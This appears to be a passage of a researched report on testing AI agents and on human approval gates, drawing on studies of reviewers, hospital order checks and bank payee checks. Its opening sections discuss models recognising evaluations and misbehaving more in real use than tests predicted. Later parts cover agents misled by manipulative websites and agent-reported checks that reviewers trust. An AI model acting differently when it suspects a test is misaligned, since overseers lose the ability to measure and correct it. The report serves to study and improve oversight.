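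The firm should also check its instructions for signs of a test. A prompt that begins "You are in the staging environment" reveals the test to the model, and so does a folder called "eval_cases". Keeping the test cases private also helps. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends limiting what models learn about evaluations during training.

OpenAI reports that models are getting better at spotting artificial data, inconsistent replies from tools and obstacles that seem designed to test something. A firm that upgrades its agent's model therefore can't assume that a sandbox that looked realistic to the old model will still be convincing to the new one.

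Replaying real cases removes many of the cues in the data that could reveal a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To predict how a new model would behave, they cut off earlier conversations after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Models showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. When a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

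This works less well for agents, because the replay has to invent the tools' replies. In the replay of coding tasks, OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real record from each pair, and the judge chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would score about 50%, so the simulation was good but still distinguishable. Williams and colleagues found that differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of their largest errors. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common in real use as they had predicted.

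Shadow mode is more realistic, since an agent preparing today's payments sees real suppliers and this morning's balances. But its payments never go out, so an agent that checks the ledger an hour later may notice that they are missing. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that even an agent that never suspects a test may act differently later if the test didn't match its eventual job.

A firm can measure the effect of cues. It could give the agent the same 300 invoices with changed bank details in two separate runs, once with obvious test names and once with realistic ones, and count how often the agent stops to ask. If it asks about 285 of the invoices with test names but only 240 of those with realistic names, the cues raise the rate of asking by 15 percentage points. If the two counts match, either the cues make no difference or the agent recognised both sets as tests. To tell which,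 the firm would have to compare the counts with how often the agent asks about such invoices in a limited live pilot.

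## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when shown a preview?

Testing can't rule out every mistake, so a firm that lets an agent prepare payments, drug orders or court filings relies on someone to catch the rest at the approval gate. In the Caper study, another AI model did the checking. Results with human reviewers have been fairly discouraging. In the two experiments where a catch rate can be calculated, people missed 46% and 61% of the faults and were often confident about work they had wrongly accepted.

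Most participants were online volunteers, technology employees or people at universities, not accountants, doctors or lawyers at work. A pharmacist might catch more mistakes than these participants did because she knows more about doses than a volunteer knows about currency orders, and she is accountable for errors. She might also catch fewer if she has already approved dozens of orders that day and is paying less attention. The rates below could therefore be too low or too high for these professions.

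### Editing the plan and approving each action

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. People in a pilot study had considered three of the tasks riskier: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair. The others were setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is weak by today's standards. It wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one tool call.

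The researchers split the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. The groups differed in whether people could edit the plan and whether they reviewed each tool call before it ran. Reviewers could approve the call, ask the agent to try again or specify a different call themselves. The table gives the share of tasks that ended with the right result.

| | Agent makes the calls alone | User reviews each call |
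|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan stands | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Getting involved in both stages raised accuracy by at most a couple of points and took more mental effort. Yet 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who reviewed calls intervened at least once.

This is partly because edits improved some plans and made others worse. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent made only one call per step, so it skipped a transaction. The task never succeeded with the original plan, and it succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time when people could edit the plan. The researchers rated the original plans for the three low-risk tasks 5 out of 5, but the average ratings fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. For the alarm task, the share of correct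 results dropped from 89–95% to 75–82%.

All three high-risk tasks started with imperfect plans, yet 79% to 97% of the people who saw these plans unedited trusted them to work. The researchers, He and colleagues, suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them convincing. But these percentages somewhat overstate how gullible people were, because the researchers counted trust as misplaced whenever a plan scored below 5, and the imperfect credit card plan still produced the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. Trust in the currency plan is harder to defend, because that plan never worked, yet 80% to 89% of people trusted it.

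Reviewing individual calls helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, reviewing the calls raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, but more than three-quarters of the reviewers still ended up with the wrong result. On a stricter measure, which required exactly the expected sequence of calls, the share rose from 5% to 22%.

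A good plan is also a poor substitute for a preview of the action itself. For example, a clerk who approves "pay the supplier's latest invoice" hasn't yet seen the account number. Of 717 cases where the agent had a top-rated plan, 235 still had a wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid call.

### Does a clearer display help?

Perhaps people miss mistakes because the software makes them hard to find. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, investigated this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

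The first study used the standard display, a long record of the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different questions, so the specification may have had easier ones. People who accepted a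 wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, which could be why the flowchart, which shows little except the process, did worst.

The third study added the specification to the full record and linked the two, so clicking a requirement brought up the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the old display and 77% with the new one.

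The researchers report such differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. For example, people who correctly recognised a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. That is 41 seconds less, and the spread was about 62 seconds, so g is roughly −41/62, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

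The new display had only a small effect on accuracy (g = 0.18). It had a larger effect on confidence when people had missed a wrong answer (g = 0.85). In those cases, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. All these estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for the effect on confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero.

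People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, a figure calculated from the published averages. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because people rejected no correct answers with it, compared with two with the old one.

The green ticks beside the requirements may explain reviewers' extra confidence. The researchers wrote the specifications by hand but based them on the agent's record. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick, which repeated the mistake but looked like independent confirmation.

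Participants reviewed finished answers, so they didn't have to decide whether to let an action go ahead. They could also search the web and redo the task, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday use.

### Checks that can't find the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an approval gate, because participants had to decide when an agent's work was ready to hand over. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct program, one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a "silent" fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

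Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

In one billing task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Someone who entered a charge of 50 pounds and a refund of 50 pounds would see a balance of 50 pounds instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the error.

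Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent fault.

| Stage reached | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the automatic one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two faults without going through all these stages. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but many of the checks were general, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five cases, people had evidence of the fault on their screen and didn't recognise it.

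After seeing which of their first three programs had really worked, people fixed 51% of the silent faults in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they aimed the checks better and understood the results better. Some of the gain may have come from practice. Still, it suggests that a firm that plants known errors to test its reviewers could help them improve with little effort by telling them afterwards which errors they missed.

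Experienced programmers also rely on automatic checks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company. They sometimes treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. The interviews don't show how many faults the developers missed. The equivalent in an accounts department would be a clerk who trusts a payment to a fraudster because it is marked "all checks passed".

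### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some mistakes start with a third party that is trying to mislead the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, website designs that trick or push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on the other eight. When supervising, they watched recordings of the agent and could let it continue or, if they disagreed with it, skip the task.

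People avoided 10 of the 16 tricks more often when supervising Operator than when working alone. The avoidance rate stayed at 100% for four tricks and fell for two. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, which seems to include the four ties.) But much of the success was due to the agent, which avoided 11 of the tricks when the researchers tested it without a supervisor. On the other five tasks, Operator stopped to ask the user, so those five are the best evidence of what people contributed.

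| Trick | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so one person changes it by around 9 points. The results are mildly encouraging because supervision helped with four of the five. However, some of the benefit came from people abandoning tasks. They often did this when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and stopping protected them whether or not they had spotted the trick. An accounts department that stopped work as readily would leave many genuine invoices unpaid.

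Supervisors also paid less attention to anything the agent hadn't chosen. They said they had noticed nothing manipulative 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One person accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and realised only on returning to the website that they might be too small. A payment preview can narrow attention in the same way. If it shows one invoice for £6,200, the clerk has no reason to look for the credit note the same supplier sent last week.

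### Approval fatigue

People in these experiments reviewed only a handful of cases, but a working approval gate may produce dozens of requests a day, nearly all of them correct. The resulting decline in attention, called approval fatigue, causes the "always allow" clicks that Wang and colleagues describe. It is partly rational, because after 200 correct payments, reading the next one closely is usually a waste of time.

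Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. The experiment also suggests that vigilance can fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a program that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when they had received one correct program in between. This is weak evidence because only six people contributed to the second figure.

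A high approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, either in users who approve an agent's permission requests or in doctors who sign nearly all of its drafts unchanged. Suppose users approve 930 of 1,000 permission requests, and 70 of the 1,000 are harmful. If users refuse exactly those 70, the catch rate is 100%. If they refuse 70 harmless requests instead, the approval rate is still 93% but the catch rate is zero. If the agent rarely proposes anything harmful, 93% may even be too low, because most of the refusals would block harmless requests.

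Reviewing a sample a second time or planting errors would distinguish these cases. Response times are a clue that is easier to collect. Someone who approves a batch of 40 payments in two seconds hasn't read it, even if every payment was correct.

### When should the software ask?

Asking users for confirmation less often can reduce fatigue. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model for choosing when an agent should stop to ask. The model balances the time users waste by checking every step against the risk that, if they check only at the end, an early error will have spoiled everything after it.

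The model came out of a preliminary study in which eight people used real agents. When the result looked wrong, they usually went through the record from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from there. The model turns this pattern into four assumptions:

- Every result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well enough to jump straight to the error, so she searches step by step.
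- An error makes all later steps wrong until the agent corrects it.
- Once the user has approved a step, that step and everything before it are correct.

Suppose the user last approved step i, and the software is considering step j for the next check. The expected time to finish the task is then

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(m) + E(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

C is the time the check takes. P is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is right, and V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the task if all later checks are in the best places. The sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j where the first error could be, and F(m) is the probability that it is there. D(m) is the time the user needs to find the error, E(m) the time to explain the correction, and R(m) the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j. The task then continues from step m − 1, the last correct one. The software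 works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the j with the smallest T for each i.

A two-step task shows how the balance tips. Suppose an agent finds an invoice and then fills in a draft payment, and gets each step right 70% of the time. A check takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step to find an error takes 5, and redoing a step takes 20. (The time to explain a correction drops out, because every error needs one wherever the checks are.)

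With a check after each step, one step takes 5 + 0.3 × (5 + 20) = 12.5 seconds. The redone step can fail too, so the expected total is 12.5 / 0.7, or about 17.9 seconds per step and 35.7 seconds for two.

With a single check at the end, there is a 30% chance that the first step was wrong. The user then spends 5 seconds finding the error, the agent takes 40 to redo both steps, and the user has to check again from the start. There is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that only the second step was wrong. Finding that error takes 10 seconds, redoing the step takes 20, and getting it right takes another 17.9 on average. The sum is 5 + 0.3 × 45 + 0.21 × 47.9, or about 28.6 seconds. The task starts over 30% of the time, so dividing by 0.7 gives a total of 40.8 seconds. Checking each step is about 5 seconds faster. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, a single check is faster, taking 14.4 seconds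 compared with 16.7 for two checks.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent made preset errors while shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. With the model's checks, people finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.5% faster than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the model's checks. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

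The average saving is probably too high, because every pair of trials in the comparison seems to have contained an error. In the shopping task, the researchers assumed that the agent gets each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time, so about a third of such tasks should have no error (0.875^8 is 34%). Extra checks on those tasks only take up time.

A bigger problem for high-stakes work is that the model assumes the user notices an error whenever the software asks her to check. If she misses half of them, as people did in the other experiments, the model treats those faulty steps as safe, and she won't look at them again when something goes wrong later. Even in the preliminary study, people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The user test measured time and preference, so it doesn't show whether the extra checks helped people catch more errors.

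The model also counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, but a payment that has reached a fraudster's account can't be redone. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and propose that future versions include factors other than time, and perhaps compulsory checks for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is. The current model is better suited to deciding when a clerk should review an agent's drafts than to deciding whether someone should check a payment before it is sent.

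### What separates the displays that help

People were bad at catching an agent's mistakes when they judged from the preview whether its approach sounded sensible. A plan or flowchart of reasonable steps can be convincing and still lead to the wrong account. People had a better chance when they could compare a specific result with a specific requirement, as a clerk can when a preview shows both the old and new account numbers.

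Human reviewers, like Caper's automated approver, also need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. A preview should show a tick beside a fact only if software has checked it against the bank's or hospital's own records. A tick based only on the agent's claim is probably worse than no tick at all.

A good preview would also list what the agent guessed or couldn't find. Participants in the Microsoft studies particularly liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and a line reading "child's price not found, estimated" might have prevented some of the errors in the aquarium calculations. The preview would also show what the automatic checks didn't cover, so a clerk who read "Format, supplier and total checked; owner of account not checked" would know she still had to check who owned the account.

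These recommendations are inferences from small experiments, none of which tested such a display on payments, drug orders or court filings. A better display also can't replace the reviewer's knowledge of the work. Advanced programmers fixed silent faults more than three times as often as beginners using the same screen, so a firm may gain more by having someone who knows the work approve payments than by redesigning the display.

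## Have confirmation steps reduced errors in hospitals and banks?

Hospitals have tested confirmation steps on thousands of clinicians during ordinary work, so their results are a better guide to everyday use than small experiments with volunteers. In the largest trial, having clinicians retype a patient's details before placing orders cut one type of error by about 40%, while a single confirming click cut it by 16%. Banks have also added confirmation steps, but their effect is much harder to measure. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people checking their own actions, and checking an agent's actions is probably harder.

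### An order for the wrong patient

*One Catastrophic Error Led to a Career Preventing Wrong Patient Ordering Errors* (Adelman, 2023) describes a case that led to the trial. A junior doctor meant to order methadone, a strong opioid, for a 35-year-old man, but clicked on an elderly woman's record instead. A pharmacist approved the order and a trainee nurse gave the woman the drug. Hours later, staff found her unresponsive and moved her to intensive care.

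Three people handled the order, but only the first knew which patient it was meant for. The pharmacist and the nurse could have asked why a woman with bronchitis and an irregular heartbeat needed methadone. But the order was properly made out in her name, and nothing in it showed that it was meant for someone else. Like the pharmacist, someone who approves an agent's drafts often can't tell from the draft what was intended.

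### Counting mistakes that people corrected

Hospital staff rarely report orders placed for the wrong patient. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports had suggested an average of nine such orders per hospital a year. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) instead searched the ordering software's records for cases where a clinician placed an order, cancelled it within ten minutes, and then placed it for a different patient within the next ten minutes. When they phoned clinicians about these cases, 170 of 223 (76.2%) turned out to be wrong-patient orders.

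The pattern occurred 6,885 times in 2009 at the four hospitals studied, according to Classen and Adelman's slides in *A National Web Conference on Assessing Safety Risks Associated With EHRs* (2016). If 76.2% of those events were real errors, clinicians placed about 5,246 orders for the wrong patient that year, or 14 a day. They cancelled these orders after 78 seconds on average.

*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the measure captures only errors that someone caught and corrected before they reached the patient. It wouldn't have counted the methadone order. A drop in the count could therefore mean that clinicians made fewer mistakes or that they noticed fewer. Researchers generally assume that caught and uncaught errors have the same causes, so a step that prevents one kind also prevents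 the other. That is plausible, but the count can't confirm it.

In some studies, a higher error count would be a good result. AHRQ (2022), the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a project in which alerts asked clinicians what condition a drug was meant to treat. The researchers hoped that clinicians would catch more of their own errors. They predicted that self-caught wrong-drug and wrong-patient errors, combined, would rise by about a quarter, from 158 to 196 per 100,000 orders.

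### The trial of three ordering screens

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and examined 901,776 ordering sessions. The control group of 1,419 ordered as usual. Another 1,352 saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to continue. The remaining 1,257 had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the order screen.

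The click cut the odds of a cancelled and re-entered order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%). Retyping cut them by 40% (29% to 50%), or 41% in Adelman's later accounts. Because clinicians were randomly assigned to large groups, the confirmation steps almost certainly caused these reductions. The benefit of retyping is well established, but the click's effect could be close to zero.

The click added 0.5 seconds and retyping added 6.6 seconds, according to Classen and Adelman's slides. A later trial that used the same measure recorded about 185 events per 100,000 ordering sessions for hospital inpatients. At that rate, the click would take clinicians about 14 hours per 100,000 sessions and prevent about 30 events, or 28 minutes per event prevented. Retyping would take 183 hours and prevent about 74 events, or 2.5 hours for each. The click takes less time per event prevented, but retyping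 would prevent 44 more events.

Even 2.5 hours would be worth spending to prevent another methadone case. But clinicians would have corrected the counted errors anyway, usually within a couple of minutes. The step's main benefit is preventing errors that nobody would have caught, and because their number is unknown, nobody can say how much time it takes to prevent one injury.

Retyping probably worked better because clinicians had to stop and think about who the patient was, whereas anyone can click a box without reading it. Interruption or distraction caused 137 of the 170 confirmed errors. Green and Adelman (2016) explain how this happens in *New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another*. A doctor switches to another patient's record, is interrupted, and forgets that she has switched. In a review of more than 1,500 wrong-patient orders, only 3.2% involved similar names.

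### Does the effect last?

The best evidence on whether an identity check keeps working once staff are used to it comes from five emergency departments in New York City. In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a window that showed the patient's identity and couldn't be closed for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% straight away and were still 24.8% below the original rate two years later.

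In absolute terms, the immediate drop was from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Clinicians looked at the window for 4.2 seconds on average, which added about 2.1 minutes to a shift, so they saw it about 30 times per shift. The benefit lasted even though the window appeared that often, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of approval fatigue. However, the study wasn't randomised, and other things may have changed over the two years. The evidence for the immediate drop is stronger because the result held up when Green and colleagues used hospital inpatients as a comparison group.

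A smaller pilot at St. Barnabas Hospital in the Bronx came closer to repeating Adelman's retyping step by requiring emergency staff to enter the patient's initials and year of birth. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that events fell 35%, from 6.125 to 4 a week, over eight weeks in late 2015. With so few events (32, compared with 49 expected at the earlier rate), chance could explain a good part of the drop.

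The pilot also reports that the emergency department's share of all such events in the health system fell from 37% to 19%. Together with the weekly counts, these shares imply that events elsewhere rose from about 10 to 17 a week. A rise that large makes the drop in the emergency department more impressive, but it also suggests that something else was changing.

| Confirmation step | Kind of study | Added time per session | Fall in wrong-patient events |
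|---|---|---|---|
| One click (Adelman and colleagues) | Randomised trial | 0.5 seconds | 16% |
| Retyping initials, sex and age (Adelman and colleagues) | Randomised trial | 6.6 seconds | 40% |
| Window with a forced wait (Green and colleagues) | Before and after, with comparison group | 4.2 seconds | 30%, then 24.8% after two years |
| Retyping initials and birth year (St. Barnabas) | Before and after | 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 with practice | 35% over eight weeks |

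Staff at St. Barnabas could also easily pass the check without verifying anything. The window covered about three-quarters of the screen, leaving the patient's details visible in the header behind it. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* points out that a clinician could copy those details. If she had the wrong record open, the details would still match it and she would pass the check.

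A payment gate could have the same flaw. In the invoice example, the supplier's old account ended in 4417 and the new one ends in 9052. If the software asks the clerk to type the last four digits and she copies "9052" from the preview, she hasn't checked whether the account belongs to the supplier. The step is useful if she has to get the digits from somewhere else, such as last year's contract or a phone call to the supplier.

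### A restriction that made no difference

Letting clinicians open only one patient record at a time could reduce errors if switching between records causes them, and US safety guidance recommended this limit in 2016. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) tested the limit on 3,356 clinicians at a large New York health system. Half could open one record at a time and the other half up to four.

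The one-record group had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000 and the four-record group had 88.0, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a 10% reduction in the odds to a 20% increase, which rules out a benefit as large as the one from retyping.

The overall results may understate the restriction's effect, because clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66% of their sessions, so the restriction often changed nothing. But in emergency departments they had only one open in 34.5% of sessions, and error rates were still nearly the same, at 157.8 with the restriction and 161.3 without it. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups*, Adelman suspects that busy settings, not the number of open records, cause the errors.

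The restriction also seems to have done some harm. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, report that clinicians in restricted systems used colleagues' logins or gave orders by word of mouth. Updated US guidance has dropped the recommendation. Designers of gates for agents should expect similar behaviour, because an accounts clerk who finds the gate too slow may well make payments another way.

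### Displays that take no extra time

Some display changes seem to reduce errors without interrupting anyone. *Our Impact* describes a newborn intensive care unit that replaced temporary names like "Babygirl Jackson" with more distinctive ones that used the mother's first name, like "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%.

Displaying patients' photographs may also reduce errors. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined about 2.56 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the patient's photo appeared at the top of the record. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of such events in a children's hospital system. That would match the reduction from retyping without taking extra time,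 but neither study assigned photos at random. Staff may be less likely to photograph patients who arrive in an emergency, when errors are also more likely, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this.

A payment preview could use the same idea by making unusual payments look different from routine ones. For example, it could show the supplier's logo and the date of the last payment to that account, or "never" in large type if the account is new. Nobody seems to have tested this.

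### Drug alerts

Identity checks appear every time, but drug alerts are meant to appear only when the software finds a problem, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination. Even so, a 2006 review by Van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

A high override rate, like a high approval rate, is hard to interpret. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts, and reviewers considered roughly half of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians are right to dismiss an alert about a drug the patient has taken safely for years, but if they dismiss such alerts all day, they may also dismiss an important one.

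The software also misses dangerous orders. Classen and Adelman's slides describe a test in which a doctor enters orders that would seriously harm a fictitious patient and records whether the software responds. In an early version of the test at 63 hospitals, the software detected only 53% of the orders that would have been fatal. Alerts can therefore fail because the software misses the problem or because the doctor dismisses the warning.

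In a study cited in the slides, hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for each 5% increase in their score on this test. The result is consistent with good alerts preventing harm, but well-run hospitals may have better software and also have fewer injuries for other reasons.

### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

Some hospitals' record systems now draft replies to patients' messages for a doctor to edit and send. Reviewing these drafts is much closer to approving an agent's work, because the doctor is judging something she didn't write.

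In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. They sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

These doctors did no better than the participants in the laboratory studies of agent oversight, so professional knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee careful checking. The doctors may have been less careful than in practice because no real patient would read the replies, or more careful because they weren't answering messages at the end of a long clinic.

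Two early studies of live use don't show whether having clinicians review drafts reduced errors, because neither measured how many errors reached patients. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians used about a fifth of the available drafts and felt less burdened, though they didn't save time. At the University of California San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians with access to drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages. They may have been checking the drafts carefully, or they may just have had more text to read.

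### Checking the name on a bank account

Banks used to send transfers by account number alone. If a clerk entered a supplier's name with a fraudster's account number, the bank paid the fraudster. Britain's largest banks introduced a check called Confirmation of Payee in 2020, and most others have followed. Before the payer confirms a new payment, her bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name matches the account. The answer is a match, a close match or no match, and she can usually go ahead regardless.

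Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, free of charge. The EU rules let business customers opt out when they submit payments in a batch. Opting out is convenient for a firm with thousands of familiar suppliers, but it is risky if the firm's agent has just put a new account number into a batch of 40 payments.

The check has a big advantage over most previews because the answer comes from the bank that holds the account, so neither the payer's mistake nor the fraudster's invoice can change it. But a fraudster can explain away a warning in advance, for example by writing that "our new account is in our parent company's name", or open an account in a similar name. The check also can't detect that the amount is wrong or that the firm has already paid the invoice.

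Published fraud figures don't isolate the check's effect, so their rises and falls can't be taken as a measure of how well it worked. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counts losses to scams in which victims authorise the payment themselves. These losses were about £456 million in 2019, £421 million in 2020, £583 million in 2021 and £451 million in 2024.

The totals include scams that a name check can't stop, such as fake investments where the victim willingly pays the account holder named on the screen. They also reflect the pandemic, banks' other fraud controls and, from October 2024, new rules on reimbursing victims. They exclude honest mistakes with account numbers. Large British banks adopted the check years before many smaller ones, so researchers could compare the two groups, but fraudsters may have moved to the banks without it, which would skew the comparison. The EU's version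 is too new for long-term figures.

### Citibank's 894 million dollars

Several careful people can approve an action they have misunderstood, as happened at Citibank in August 2020. Citibank handled payments on a loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them the loan's entire outstanding principal from its own money, for a total of about $894 million.

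Staff had to enter the transaction in the bank's loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and change three settings to direct the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. The employee who prepared the payment changed only one setting, believing that was enough. A second employee who checked the entry and a senior manager who approved it both made the same assumption.

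The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show the amount. The staff expected the interest to leave, so the warning seemed normal. They discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return about 500 million dollars, and a trial judge sided with them in 2021. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2022.

Citibank's approvers checked the settings, but they all misunderstood what the settings did in the same way. A fourth approver with the same misunderstanding would probably have approved the payment too. They needed a preview of the effect, such as "894 million dollars will leave the bank, of which 7.8 million is interest". A run on a copy of the system or a staged entry could have shown this if the software calculated the outgoing total before release.

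### How far this carries over to agents

The identity checks worked because clinicians already knew which patient they meant, so retyping the details gave them a chance to notice that they had opened someone else's record. A similar check could catch the error if a doctor asks an agent to order potassium for Mrs Hughes and the agent drafts the order for Mrs Hussain. But if the agent monitors the ward and drafts orders unprompted, the doctor has no patient in mind. She is then more like the pharmacist in the methadone case, and she learns little by confirming the name on the draft. She would have to look at the blood test that prompted the order.

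An agent will probably make different mistakes from an interrupted doctor. Phone calls don't interrupt it halfway through an order, but it can confuse two records or use an old result. Requiring the agent to retype the patient's initials and age wouldn't catch a mix-up, because it can copy them from whichever record it has open. A person has to do the check, or software has to compare the order with information the agent didn't supply.

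Wrong-patient orders are also only a small part of the problem. Spector and colleagues examined a year of orders at a large health system and found that clinicians had quickly cancelled and re-entered 11,537 for another patient and 112,114 for the same patient with some detail changed, such as the dose or route. Not all of these were errors. Still, an identity check would not prevent most of the mistakes an agent ordering potassium might make, and no trial here shows that making doctors retype a dose would help.

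Hospitals would also have trouble measuring whether confirmation steps reduce agents' errors. The standard search finds orders that a clinician cancels and re-enters herself, and it excludes computer-generated orders, so it would miss an agent's order that a doctor cancelled. If a hospital handed ordering over to agents, its recorded error rate could fall only because fewer orders qualified for the count. It would need a new measure, such as how often doctors correct an agent's order within half an hour of signing it.

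Payee-name checks carry over to AI agents with the fewest changes, since the receiving bank's answer doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent entered the payment. The weak point is the handling of mismatches. If the bank sends the warning to the agent, the agent may find a reason to continue, especially if a forged invoice supplied one. The firm should automatically hold every mismatched payment and send the warning to a clerk, rather than let the agent decide which mismatches are harmless.

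## Do previews mainly increase use and trust?

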